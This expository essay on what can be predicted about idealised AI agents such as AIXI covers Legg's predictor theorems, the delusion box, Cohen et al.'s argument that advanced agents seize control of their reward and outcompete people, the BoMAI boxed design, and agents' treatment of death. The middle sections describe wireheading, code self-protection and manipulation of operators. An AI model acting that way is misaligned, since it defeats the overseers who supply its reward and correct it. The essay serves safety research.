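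On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found in collaboration with the AI model Claude. The proof, which is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, shows that the machine runs forever. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

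The machine did not change that month. In a footnote about earlier attempts to measure the complexity of conjectures, Yedidia and Aaronson point out that Fermat's last theorem now has a complexity of 1. Once we know that a machine runs forever, we can replace it with a one-state machine that does the same. By this measure, the proof reduced the complexity of the Riemann hypothesis from at most 5,372 states to 1.

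Their other machine has 4,888 states and halts only if the Goldbach conjecture is false. The conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It was still open in September 2026, when the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that an OpenAI model had proved a weaker version, in which each of the two numbers only needs an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (*GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破*, 2026). For example, 10 = 8 + 2 counts because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2. A machine that looks for exceptions to the weaker version will therefore run forever, but the proof doesn't settle whether the Goldbach machine halts.

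If the Goldbach conjecture is false, the machine will eventually find an exception, and its run will be a disproof. So if ZFC cannot settle the conjecture, the conjecture is true.

### Why every predictor has a blind spot

So far the forecaster has had the program's text. A forecaster may instead have only the program's past outputs and a general method for predicting what comes next. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), studied how well such a method can predict if it is itself a program.

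Legg's predictor is a program that reads any finite string of bits and always outputs a guess for the next one. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Nobody needs to know when that point comes, and the predictor can have unlimited time, memory and data.

Every computable predictor nevertheless fails on some computable sequence. To construct one, we run the predictor at each step and write down the opposite of its guess, the same trick that showed Solomonoff's M to be incomputable. For example, take a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 in a tie. It starts with 0, so we write 1. It then guesses 1, so we write 0, which makes a tie again. The result is the simple pattern 101010…, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. A better predictor would learn this pattern but would fail on the sequence built from its own guesses.

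The program for the bad sequence consists of the predictor plus a few instructions to flip its guesses. The sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than the predictor:

K(sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + c, where c doesn't depend on the predictor.

Guessing at random doesn't help the predictor much, because the program that generates the sequence can estimate the probability of each guess and output the less likely bit. This keeps the predictor's success rate at about one half or lower.

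Now suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Its own bad sequence must have a complexity above n, so the predictor's complexity must be at least about n too:

K(predictor) > n − c.

A predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to 10,000 bits therefore needs a program of nearly 10,000 bits, however much computing power it has. A simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself, but not all sequences up to that complexity. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that ends in endless zeros, even if a million random bits come first.

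### Powerful predictors that nobody can identify

Legg describes a predictor that comes close to this limit. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and looks for one whose output agrees with the data. Some of these programs stop producing output, so the predictor can't wait for all of them. Its design therefore includes the number h of programs that produce endless output. To predict the next bit after k bits, the predictor waits until h programs have each printed k + 1 bits, then uses one that matches the data. Once k is large enough, only the programs with endless output get that far, and the predictor settles on a correct one.

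Writing down h takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits. For n = 1,000 that is about 1,021 bits, plus a constant for the rest of the program. We know that one of the numbers below 2^1001 would make the predictor work, but we don't know which one. No general method can find it, because h contains the answers to a great many halting questions.

Legg proved that for any suitable formal system there is a limit m such that, for every n above m, the system can't prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. Suppose it could, for n = 10,000. We could then write a program that searches the system's proofs until it finds such a proof, and prints its predictor. If the proof system and the search code take 1,000 bits, specifying the number 10,000 takes only a few more. The predictor's complexity would therefore be little more than 1,000 bits, but by the previous theorem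 it must be nearly 10,000.

Legg states the theorem for consistent systems, but the argument needs the slightly stronger assumption that whatever the system proves about predictors is true. Legg estimates that m would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, so the limit applies to quite small programs.

But these theorems matter less in practice than they first seem to. Legg also shows that one small, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program computes the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large n. If a sequence requires a complicated predictor, then any program that computes it must take at least 2ⁿ steps for infinitely many n. At the 300th bit, 2ⁿ is already about 10^90, so no physical process could compute such a sequence for long.

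But the small predictor is itself exponentially slow. The original argument works again if we count running time as part of complexity, because flipping a guess adds almost no complexity. A simple, fast predictor therefore fails on a sequence that is simple and nearly as fast to produce. This version applies to real forecasting software. Legg extends the theorems to computable agents that learn from rewards, since they must predict the rewards their actions will bring.

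These results don't apply to Solomonoff's predictor because it isn't a program. Its definition takes one line, and it learns every computable sequence. Constructing a sequence it fails to learn would require computing its guesses, which is impossible. Such a sequence exists, but it is incomputable. Any program that approximates Solomonoff's predictor and always gives an answer is a predictor in Legg's sense, so there is a computable sequence it fails to learn.

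### Agents that predict each other

The bad sequences in Legg's proof come from a program designed to contradict the predictor. An opponent in a game has good reason to do the same.

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with access to each other's code. The first simulates the second so that it can make the same choice, and the second simulates the first so that it can make the opposite choice. Each simulation then starts another one inside it, and neither player ever makes a choice. A player with much more computing time can win every round against an opponent that stops after a fixed number of steps, by simulating that opponent to the end, but the two players can't both have this advantage over each other.

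In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a related result about players who learn from each other's past choices. They took games such as repeated matching pennies, changed the payoffs by small random amounts, and let each player know only its own payoffs. Perfectly rational players of these games can't always learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever learning rules they use.

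The reason is easiest to see if the players care only about the next round. Unless a player expects exactly the same reward from heads and tails, it is certain to choose the one with the higher expected reward. If the first player is certain to choose heads and the second predicts this, the second chooses tails. But if the first player predicts that, it also chooses tails, so the second player's prediction was wrong. In the ordinary game, both players can avoid this problem by tossing coins, because each then expects the same reward from heads and tails. The random changes to the payoffs prevent this, because a player might now expect equal rewards only if its opponent chooses heads with a probability of exactly 0.5037…, and a prediction learned from past choices will almost never match this number exactly.

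In an earlier, more encouraging result, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993) showed that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule learn to predict how the game will go, as long as each gives some weight from the start to the strategy the other is really using. AIQI also needs this condition, called a grain of truth. It is hard to satisfy because the best strategy for a player who considers a certain class of strategies possible often lies outside that class, as it does for AIXI.

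The reflective oracle that Kim and Lee use for AIQI avoids this problem. It answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability above p?", where the program may toss coins and consult the oracle itself. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random. A program could ask the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above 1/2 and then do the opposite, so no fixed answer would be correct. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

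In 2016, Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein used such an oracle to solve the grain-of-truth problem for a very broad class. The class contains every computable environment and the agents that act optimally given beliefs over the class, so an agent's hypotheses can include others like itself. They proved that agents using Thompson sampling converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do much better by changing only its own policy. Agents that always maximise expected reward, as AIXI does, may not converge to one, because a dogmatic prior can keep them following a bad policy.

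This doesn't refute Foster and Young. If payoffs can take any value in a continuous range, no prior can give every possible opponent positive weight. The oracle is also uncomputable, although Leike and colleagues showed that one version is limit computable.

For an outside forecaster, the oracle is part of the mechanism, along with the agents' code. Suppose two agents win if they drive on the same side of the road and lose otherwise. One reflective oracle may lead both to drive on the left, and another may lead both to drive on the right. Someone who knows the complete code of both agents, but not which oracle they use, can't tell which side they will choose.

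*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Unlike AIXI, which treats its next action as a free choice that reveals nothing about the world, these agents treat their own next action as evidence about it, because the same program might also control other agents.

This can change what they do. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner nothing. An agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other player runs the same program and will make the same choice. Otherwise, it expects the other to cooperate half the time. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.7, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The agent cooperates, while AIXI would defect in a single round. Philosophers disagree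 about whether an agent should use its own choice as evidence in this way, but forecasters need to know what an agent believes about its own program to predict its choice. The paper's idealised agents can form consistent predictions of each other, although no ordinary program can run them exactly because they start from Solomonoff's prior.

### Must a smarter agent be unpredictable?

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that, unlike the results above, depends on a difference in intelligence. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so nobody can precisely and consistently predict its actions, even if they know its goals.

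Whether the person must be as smart depends on which decisions they can predict. If a superintelligence controlled the lever machine, where the best it can do is press every 5 steps, a child could predict everything it did from then on. The child would still be less intelligent, because the superintelligence could also have handled many situations that never came up.

The argument works better if the person can predict the system in every possible situation, as in Soares and Fallenstein's argument about successors. Such a person could get the same Legg–Hutter score by acting as the system would, because the score depends only on an agent's policy. A person who can't reach that score must therefore be unable to predict the system in at least one situation, though possibly only one, which may never arise.

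Yampolskiy's argument also requires the person to predict unaided and in time. Someone who predicts Stockfish's moves by running a copy is no better at chess than before. Someone who needs a year to work out each move might predict a game perfectly and still lose on time. So the argument shows that an unaided person can't match every decision of a smarter system, but it doesn't rule out prediction with the help of a copy or another powerful computer.

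The proof also doesn't show how many predictions will fail. Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence. Legg's examples show that this can't be a general law, at least for complexity. A predictor that always guesses 0 eventually makes only correct predictions on some sequences far more complex than itself, while one that guesses the more common bit never stops making mistakes on 101010…. According to a passage Yampolskiy quotes from Arbital, an online reference on AI alignment, even a system less capable than we are may surprise us, because it searches among options that people find hard to imagine.

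Yampolskiy accepts that we can predict some things about a superintelligence. He grants that statistical predictions can beat chance and that we can often foresee a system's overall behaviour without knowing its intermediate steps. He also quotes Nick Bostrom, who thought that the values of a superintelligence's creators might allow quite detailed predictions, and Michael Nielsen, who suggested using the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities.

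The paper's conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever doesn't follow from this proof alone. We can know, without predicting any of its other commands, that the controller with the filter will never output HAMMER. The paper also quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian as saying that Turing and Alonzo Church showed we can't ensure certain properties of an algorithm without running it. But Turing's and Church's theorems only rule out a single method that works for all algorithms, so we may still be able to prove such a property of a particular algorithm. Running an algorithm also can't establish that something never happens, unless the run ends or starts to repeat itself.

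Unpredictability is more dangerous when nobody can list the harmful actions in advance. The filter blocks HAMMER, but it would let through any other sequence of commands that breaks the lever, and a more capable agent is more likely to find one.

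## What can be predicted of these agents without running them

Vingean uncertainty means being surer of the result a capable agent will achieve than of its next action. For example, we can be confident that Stockfish will beat a weekend chess player but less sure which move it will play next.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show that our confidence in the result of a game against Deep Blue doesn't come from forecasting its moves. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, we assign a probability to each legal move. An imaginary player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Our forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but we expect to do much better against RandomBlue. A move we thought unlikely is probably a mistake if RandomBlue plays it, but if Deep Blue plays it, Deep Blue has probably seen something we missed, so our position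 is worse than we believed.

To be confident of the result, we must know the program's goal and how good it is at reaching it, and be able to describe the outcome. Very simple games are an exception to Vingean uncertainty. Anyone who knows perfect play in noughts and crosses can often predict the moves too.

AIXI meets these conditions only in part. Its equation states the goal exactly. We know less about its competence, since AIXI is the best agent on average but not in every environment. The outcome is hardest to describe, because a high reward is only a number that reaches the agent, and very different events could produce it, whereas checkmate is a definite arrangement of pieces. Even so, researchers have derived several predictions about agents like AIXI from the agents' definitions alone.

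### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine an agent whose observations and rewards pass through a "delusion box" before reaching it. With each action, the agent can also send the box a program that rewrites these inputs. A robot that could rewire its own camera would have a similar ability.

An agent that maximises reward will set the box to output a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it could get without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, since no reward exceeds 1. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

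P > 1 / (2 − r).

For r = 0.5 the threshold is two thirds, and for r = 0.9 it is about 0.91. These figures are cautious because they are based on the assumption that the agent could earn the maximum reward in a world without a box. If it would earn r there too, and trying a box that doesn't exist earns nothing, it uses the box as soon as P exceeds r. An agent with many cycles left might try the box at an even lower P to find out whether it works, as AIXI did with button a.

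Ring and Orseau compare this agent with three others. The first has a goal defined by its observations, and its payoff halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal without faking takes ten steps and three faked observations would look like success, this agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or 1/128. The second earns utility by predicting its observations, so it sets the box to output something easy to predict, such as endless zeros. Only the third, which maximises what it learns, has no lasting use for the box, because it can learn little from data it has written itself.

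Most of these results are arguments, not theorems, and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to think the box probably exists. Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. That seems too quick, since an agent that doesn't deceive itself could still do a lot of harm while searching for information. Ring and Orseau also note that the Gödel machine's proof requirement would not stop the machine from using the box.

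Ring and Orseau then allow the environment to overwrite the agent's code. Once the box supplies the maximum reward, the agent can gain only by receiving it for longer, so it has to protect its code. They show this in a special case, where the only possible change replaces the agent with a simple program that sets its rewards to 0. The best reward-maximising agent then acts exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. This is another example of Vingean uncertainty, because we can predict that the agent will seek safety but not whether it will hide, remove threats or negotiate.

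One remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that values a tidy room then gains nothing by putting a picture of one in front of its camera. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this approach, which comes from Bill Hibbard. It requires an accurate model, but an agent without one would also make more basic mistakes, such as confusing a pistol with a hair dryer. The approach is hard to apply to AIXI because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs in which nothing is labelled as a room.

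### Taking control of the reward

A delusion box is already within the agent's reach. But Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would seek control of its reward even if it had to create the opportunity itself.

Suppose a supervisor types in a score for how tidy a room is, and the agent receives the score as its reward. All the data fit both the hypothesis that the reward measures tidiness and the hypothesis that it is whatever number someone types. The two predict the same rewards until someone types a number that doesn't match the room. If the agent arranges this and the reward matches the typed number, it can rule out the first hypothesis. No observation can show the agent that something other than the number counts, because the number is the only reward it ever receives.

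The conclusion that the agent would take control needs several assumptions:

- The agent can think of both hypotheses.
- It understands the value of experiments and plans them rationally.
- Its prior doesn't strongly favour the hypothesis its designers intended.
- Testing the two hypotheses looks cheap under both of them.
- Some sequence of actions available to the agent would give it control of the reward.
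- The agent can outmanoeuvre people who try to stop it.

Even after gaining control, the agent might keep using more energy, because it could always make an interruption less likely. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the researchers' conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

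AIXI maximises reward by definition, so it isn't subject to the objection that a system trained with rewards may not end up pursuing reward. That objection may be right about trained neural networks. Evolution, for comparison, selected people for having descendants, but many of them use contraception. Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses both the objection and the comparison.

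The assumptions about available actions and the prior are easier to challenge. A program that can only output chess moves may have no way to reach the keyboard, however capable it is. Designers could also try to build a prior that favours the intended hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues discuss several other remedies, including agents that imitate people, avoid risk or optimise only for the near future, but have concerns about all of them.

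### A design without the incentive

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, had already designed a variant of AIXI meant to have no incentive to seek power over the outside world. This variant, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in replies and rewards. It maximises only the reward for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode and sets the reward for any remaining steps to 0, so the episode's rewards are fixed before BoMAI's messages can affect anything outside.

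BoMAI still has to learn how its rewards work, and its experience may fit more than one model. In one model, the reward is the number the operator types. In another, it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter later. An agent using the second model might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that changes the memory.

Cohen and colleagues address this by changing the prior to penalise models for the memory they use during an episode, but not between episodes. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens needs less memory during the episode than one that keeps track of it. If each extra memory cell halves a model's weight, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. If each cell divides the weight by 10 instead, the fraction is 10^(−20).

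*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* proves that, in the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor, to within any chosen margin. The mentor takes over for whole episodes, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot, and the probability of a takeover shrinks to zero. The paper also proves that, as the memory penalty becomes more severe, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards BoMAI will plan with a harmless model, in which nothing BoMAI causes outside its sealed room can affect its rewards in the current episode.

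Both results assume that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's real policy. The safety result also assumes that any accurate but harmful model needs more memory than the true one. As preliminary evidence for this memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues compared neural networks that did well on ten simulated control tasks. The networks for larger tasks were generally wider, from 20 units for a task with two state variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But the comparison did not include the case that matters most, in which one environment contains the whole of another.

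The proof gives no date by which BoMAI becomes harmless, and a more severe penalty may slow its learning by giving the true model less weight at the start. BoMAI also has a reason to give convincing answers, which may not be correct. It might threaten the operator, though Cohen and colleagues think the operator could defeat most threats by doing nothing outside the room. Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times over. Still, if the assumptions hold, we don't have to predict any of BoMAI's messages to predict what it will eventually not plan for.

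### Missing probability as death

Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that eventually stop producing percepts. No general method can remove them all, because that would require solving the halting problem. Suppose that, after a certain action, programs with 80 per cent of the weight would output another percept and the rest never would. The probabilities of all possible next percepts would then add up to only 0.8.

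Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, since an agent that receives no more percepts can take no more actions. They prove that an agent like AIXI treats this kind of death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0. The 0 comes from a formula that adds up rewards only over futures in which the agent keeps receiving percepts, not from anyone's choice of a value for death.

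Whether the agent chooses to live or die therefore depends on the reward scale. Suppose it has ten cycles left and can either take a safe action, which gives a reward of 0.6 per cycle, or end its life at once. The table shows what happens if the designers subtract 1 from every reward.

| Range of rewards | Ten safe cycles | Immediate death | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 0 | Stays alive |
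| −1 to 0 | 10 × (−0.4) = −4 | 0 | Dies at once |

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, because it lowers the value of every option equally. Here it lowers the value of staying alive by 10 and leaves the value of death at 0.

Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately, provided some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest using this as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous in its own way and that giving it a safe means of self-destruction would be hard.

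An agent that learns about its environment faces another problem, because it never observes its own death. Suppose it gives equal weight to a safe environment and one with a 10 per cent chance of death in each cycle. If it survives 20 cycles, the weight of the dangerous environment falls from 50 to about 11 per cent, because the chance of surviving that long there was only 12 per cent. After 50 cycles, the weight is about 0.5 per cent. This happens even if the danger is real. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying shrinks to zero along the path it follows. But AIXI learns nothing about risks it avoids, so if it never jumps off a cliff, it may always expect a jump to be fatal.

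### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question this interpretation because they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops producing percepts may just make no further predictions, while the world continues. They therefore explore treating the missing probability as ignorance, and value it by assuming the worst rewards that could follow.

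In the table's second row, the worst that could follow the supposedly fatal action is ten rewards of −1. That action is then worth −10, compared with −4 for the safe one, so the agent takes the safe action and no longer prefers death. With rewards from 0 to 1, the worst case is ten rewards of 0, and nothing changes.

The new interpretation can also make an agent take more risks. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is an even chance that the environment stops responding before giving it. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on. Always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. If stopping means death, always choosing action 2 has a value of only 2/3. If stopping means ignorance, the worst case is a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle, because 1 is the lowest reward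 in this environment. This raises the value of action 2 to 4/3, and the agent switches to it.

So a forecaster who knows the environment and all the rewards still needs to know how the agent treats missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter leave this question open. They point out that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and that one could instead rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

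### An agent outside its own world

In each of AIXI's hypotheses, a program receives actions from outside and returns percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player, who acts by pressing buttons and doesn't think the game is running their mind. But a real robot's computer is part of the world the robot acts on.

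Critics have long argued that a robot running an approximation of AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer. AIXI plans on the assumption that it will always go on choosing the best actions, so it has no reason to protect the hardware it runs on. Defenders reply that AIXI's hypotheses can include a detailed simulation of the robot, so the robot could learn from minor accidents that knocks and overheating lead to low rewards, and avoid them.

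The defenders seem right about damage that shows up in the percepts, such as a broken camera or motor, though AIXI can learn only from accidents it survives. Their reply doesn't cover damage to the calculation itself, because AIXI has no hypothesis in which its later choices are suboptimal.

Paul Christiano describes a stranger failure in *AIXI and Existential Despair*. An approximation of AIXI runs on a computer in an indestructible box, with one wire for input and one for output. Two hypotheses predict its input perfectly. In Model 1, the agent's actions determine the signal on the output wire, and physics determines everything else. In Model 2, physics determines everything, including that signal, and the model does not use the agent's actions. Model 1 has to specify which part of the universe the actions control, which Christiano supposes takes 10,000 bits, so Model 2 has about 2^10,000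 times the weight.

Under Model 2, every action leads to the same reward, so it has no effect on the agent's choice. Model 1 might still guide the agent sensibly if it were the next simplest hypothesis, but many strange ones are simpler. For example, the agent's actions might have no effect unless the agent outputs one particular string of bits, which brings a large reward. The agent would try that string, find that nothing happened, and move on to the next string. Christiano expects its behaviour to be almost completely arbitrary.

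One reply was that these strange hypotheses cancel out, because for every program that rewards a string there is another that punishes it. Christiano thought exact cancellation extremely unlikely. If one program is a single bit longer than the other, half the weight of the shorter one remains, which could still far exceed the weight of Model 1.

Another commenter objected that AIXI's programs receive actions as input and don't have to predict them, so the argument applies mainly to versions whose programs must predict actions. The objection answers only part of the argument, because connecting the input to the right wire in a simulated universe still takes bits.

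There is a better reply for the exact AIXI, because no program computes its actions after every history, so a simulation of the whole world, agent included, may eventually get them wrong. This reply does not apply to an approximation, which is an ordinary program. Christiano considered whether an approximation might avoid the problem by being too slow to check Model 2's predictions, but thought this would probably fail if the agent could observe its own hardware.

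The most direct way to put the agent inside its world is to apply Solomonoff's mixture to actions and percepts as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed that it fails, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter considered an environment in which the reward equals the last action, 0 or 1, and proved that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's model never reliably learns this rule.

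However, an adversary has to choose those sequences, and no program can generate them. Joint AIXI might never produce one. Wyeth and Hutter also proved that if we rescale the model's probabilities at each step to add up to 1, it learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. The failure to learn therefore comes from the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as death. Nobody knows whether the rescaled model also learns environments that involve chance, or whether joint AIXI behaves sensibly in ordinary ones.

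*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes joint AIXI as illustrating these problems, not as a proposed solution. Wyeth and Hutter themselves prefer the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, whose hypotheses can include agents like itself. That agent has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what it implies about systems that try to improve themselves.

### What each prediction assumes about the prior

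A dogmatic prior, which gives high probability to zero reward forever if the agent departs from a chosen policy, can override many of these predictions. Suppose the policy never uses the delusion box and ε is 0.1, as in the earlier example. Using the box is worth at most 0.091, so AIXI won't use it as long as the policy earns more than 0.1. The table shows what each prediction requires of the prior.

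| Prediction | What the prior must do |
|---|---|
| AIXI uses the delusion box | Make the box likely enough, without a large threat attached to using it |
| An advanced agent tests whether it can control its reward | Not strongly favour the intended hypothesis, and make the test look cheap |
| BoMAI stops planning for effects outside the room | Include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and penalise memory severely enough |
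| AIXI avoids an action that would kill it | Give enough weight to hypotheses in which the action is fatal and avoiding it pays |
| AIXI comes to expect that it will survive | Include a version of the true environment without the risk of death |
| An approximation of AIXI acts as if it had no control | Make worlds that ignore its actions much simpler than worlds that respond to them |

These conditions require us to know much less than the whole prior. To predict that AIXI will use the box, for example, we don't need to know how it divides its weight among the millions of hypotheses that contain a box. The two theorems about certain death don't depend on a prior, because they are about an agent that already knows its environment.

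BoMAI is also less vulnerable to dogma than AIXI. Its mentor will sometimes take actions that a dogmatic hypothesis would deter AIXI from taking, and this provides evidence that AIXI never collects.

Whether AIXI itself avoids death depends on how strong the dogma is. Suppose the policy requires AIXI to jump off a cliff, and the ordinary mixture ξ assigns a value of 0.01 to jumping and 0.6 to staying put. The dogmatic hypothesis assigns the same value to jumping but 0 to staying put. With ε = 0.1, staying put has an overall value of about 0.091 × 0.6 = 0.055, so AIXI stays put. With ε = 0.001, that value falls to about 0.0006, and AIXI jumps.

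## Whether a short, understood algorithm makes a learning system easier to inspect

Researchers could work out what AIXI would do with a delusion box because AIXI's definition specifies both its goal and its rule for choosing actions. No line of code in a large neural network specifies either. Some AI researchers have therefore hoped to build practical AI as a clear algorithm that people could understand and make safe. Others reply that a capable system must learn most of what it knows, and that this knowledge will be hard to read however clear the algorithm is.

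### The hope for legible AI

In a 2022 tweet, Yudkowsky doubted that humans could align an AI (make it pursue what its designers intend) if it consisted of matrices of billions of inscrutable floating-point numbers. These numbers, called weights, make up almost all of a language model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them.

The remark fits MIRI's earlier programme. According to one participant's reconstruction in a later online discussion, a small team of mathematically minded researchers would first work out how a program can improve itself without changing its goals. They would then write an approximation of human values into a weak starting program, add some improvised safeguards, and let the program improve. Nobody would need to be able to read the final version, because a proof would show that its goals had survived every rewrite. The Löbian obstacle stands in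 the way of this kind of proof.

So the programme required a system whose goal and method of self-improvement were readable, even if its knowledge was not.

### Are tyres black in the source code?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote in August 2025 that the tweet was confusing. He asked whether the source code of a clearly written AI would contain facts such as "tyres are usually black".

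If a system's code had to contain its knowledge of the world, people would have to type in an enormous number of facts, such as that tyres are black, along with their exceptions, such as that muddy tyres don't look black. The Cyc project began doing this in 1984 and never came close to general intelligence. Byrnes thinks that code containing all these facts would be too long and complicated to understand anyway.

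If the source code of a system that knows about tyres doesn't mention them, it must be a learning algorithm that finds out about them for itself. Such an algorithm might well be short and clear, but so is the one that produced GPT-3. The training program gives the network some text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the real one, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It then repeats this with more text.

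The same gap between an algorithm and its learned content exists in much simpler systems. Context tree weighting, the predictor in the 2011 version of AIXI, has an update rule of a few lines. But a tree that uses the last 20 bits as context can distinguish 2^20 contexts, about a million, and it stores counts of the 0s and 1s that followed each one. If we train one copy on poker and another on Pac-Man, they will have the same code but different counts, so we need both the code and the counts to work out what either copy will predict.

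Byrnes also argued that a diagram of causes and effects with 175 billion unlabelled arrows would be no easier to read than a matrix. A system with only 175,000 numbers might be easier to read, but an average adult knows about 20,000 words, so the system would have fewer than nine numbers for each word and everything the adult knows about it.

### Short programs that grow into noise

Wyeth (2025) had reached a similar conclusion in May with a different argument, in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, and described the argument as "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification". Wyeth believes that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. Having started as a short algorithm might not make it any safer by then.

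One reason to expect noise when inspecting a learning system is that a maximally compressed file looks random, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. If understanding is a kind of compression, a system that understands a great deal will look random from outside.

This argument has two weaknesses. A ZIP file also looks like noise, but anyone with the right program can turn it back into a readable document. And existing networks are far from maximally compressed. Engineers often store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and lose little accuracy, which they couldn't do if every bit mattered.

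Wyeth also cites Blum's speed-up theorem, under which some functions have no fastest program. According to a simplified account of the proof in the discussion, faster programs save time by storing a table of answers that slower ones have to compute. Better programs for such a function therefore store more and more data. But Blum constructed these functions to prove the theorem, and nobody has shown that recognising tyres or proving theorems also has no fastest program.

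Wyeth's point about safety, which doesn't depend on the noise, is that what a system optimises matters most. If a complicated algorithm and a simple one optimise the same safe thing, they may be about equally safe. It can also be hard to tell what a simple algorithm optimises. GPT-3's training rule rewards accurate prediction of the next word, but training may produce a network that internally optimises something else, a problem known as inner optimisation. Wyeth suspects that the simplest algorithms for intelligence would have this problem too.

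Even so, Wyeth thinks a deeper understanding of intelligence would probably lead to safer algorithms, because designers could choose the target more wisely. A commenter added that a well-understood design can rule out particular failures. For example, an agent with strict limits on its probabilities can't be persuaded to hand over its wallet by a stranger who promises an astronomically large but unlikely reward. The same commenter warned, though, that understanding a system often just means knowing how it will kill you.

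### What Legg's theorem implies about trained models

Wyeth's most mathematical reason is Legg's theorem that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself have about that complexity. Wyeth applies it to transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3. Their training algorithm is fairly simple, but people use a transformer after training, when it is highly complicated and picks up new patterns from the text it is given.

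The theorem applies to a program that is fixed before it receives unlimited data, so the answer depends on when we treat the program as fixed. If we fix it before training, the program is the training code, and the training text is only the start of the sequence it has to predict. The theorem implies that this short code will fail on some sequence slightly more complex than the code. It doesn't limit how much the code can store in memory as it runs, and it has no bearing on whether anyone can read what is stored.

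After training, the weights are part of the program. Anyone who has the training code, its random choices and the training data can reproduce the weights, so

K(trained model) ≤ K(training data) + l(training code and random choices) + c,

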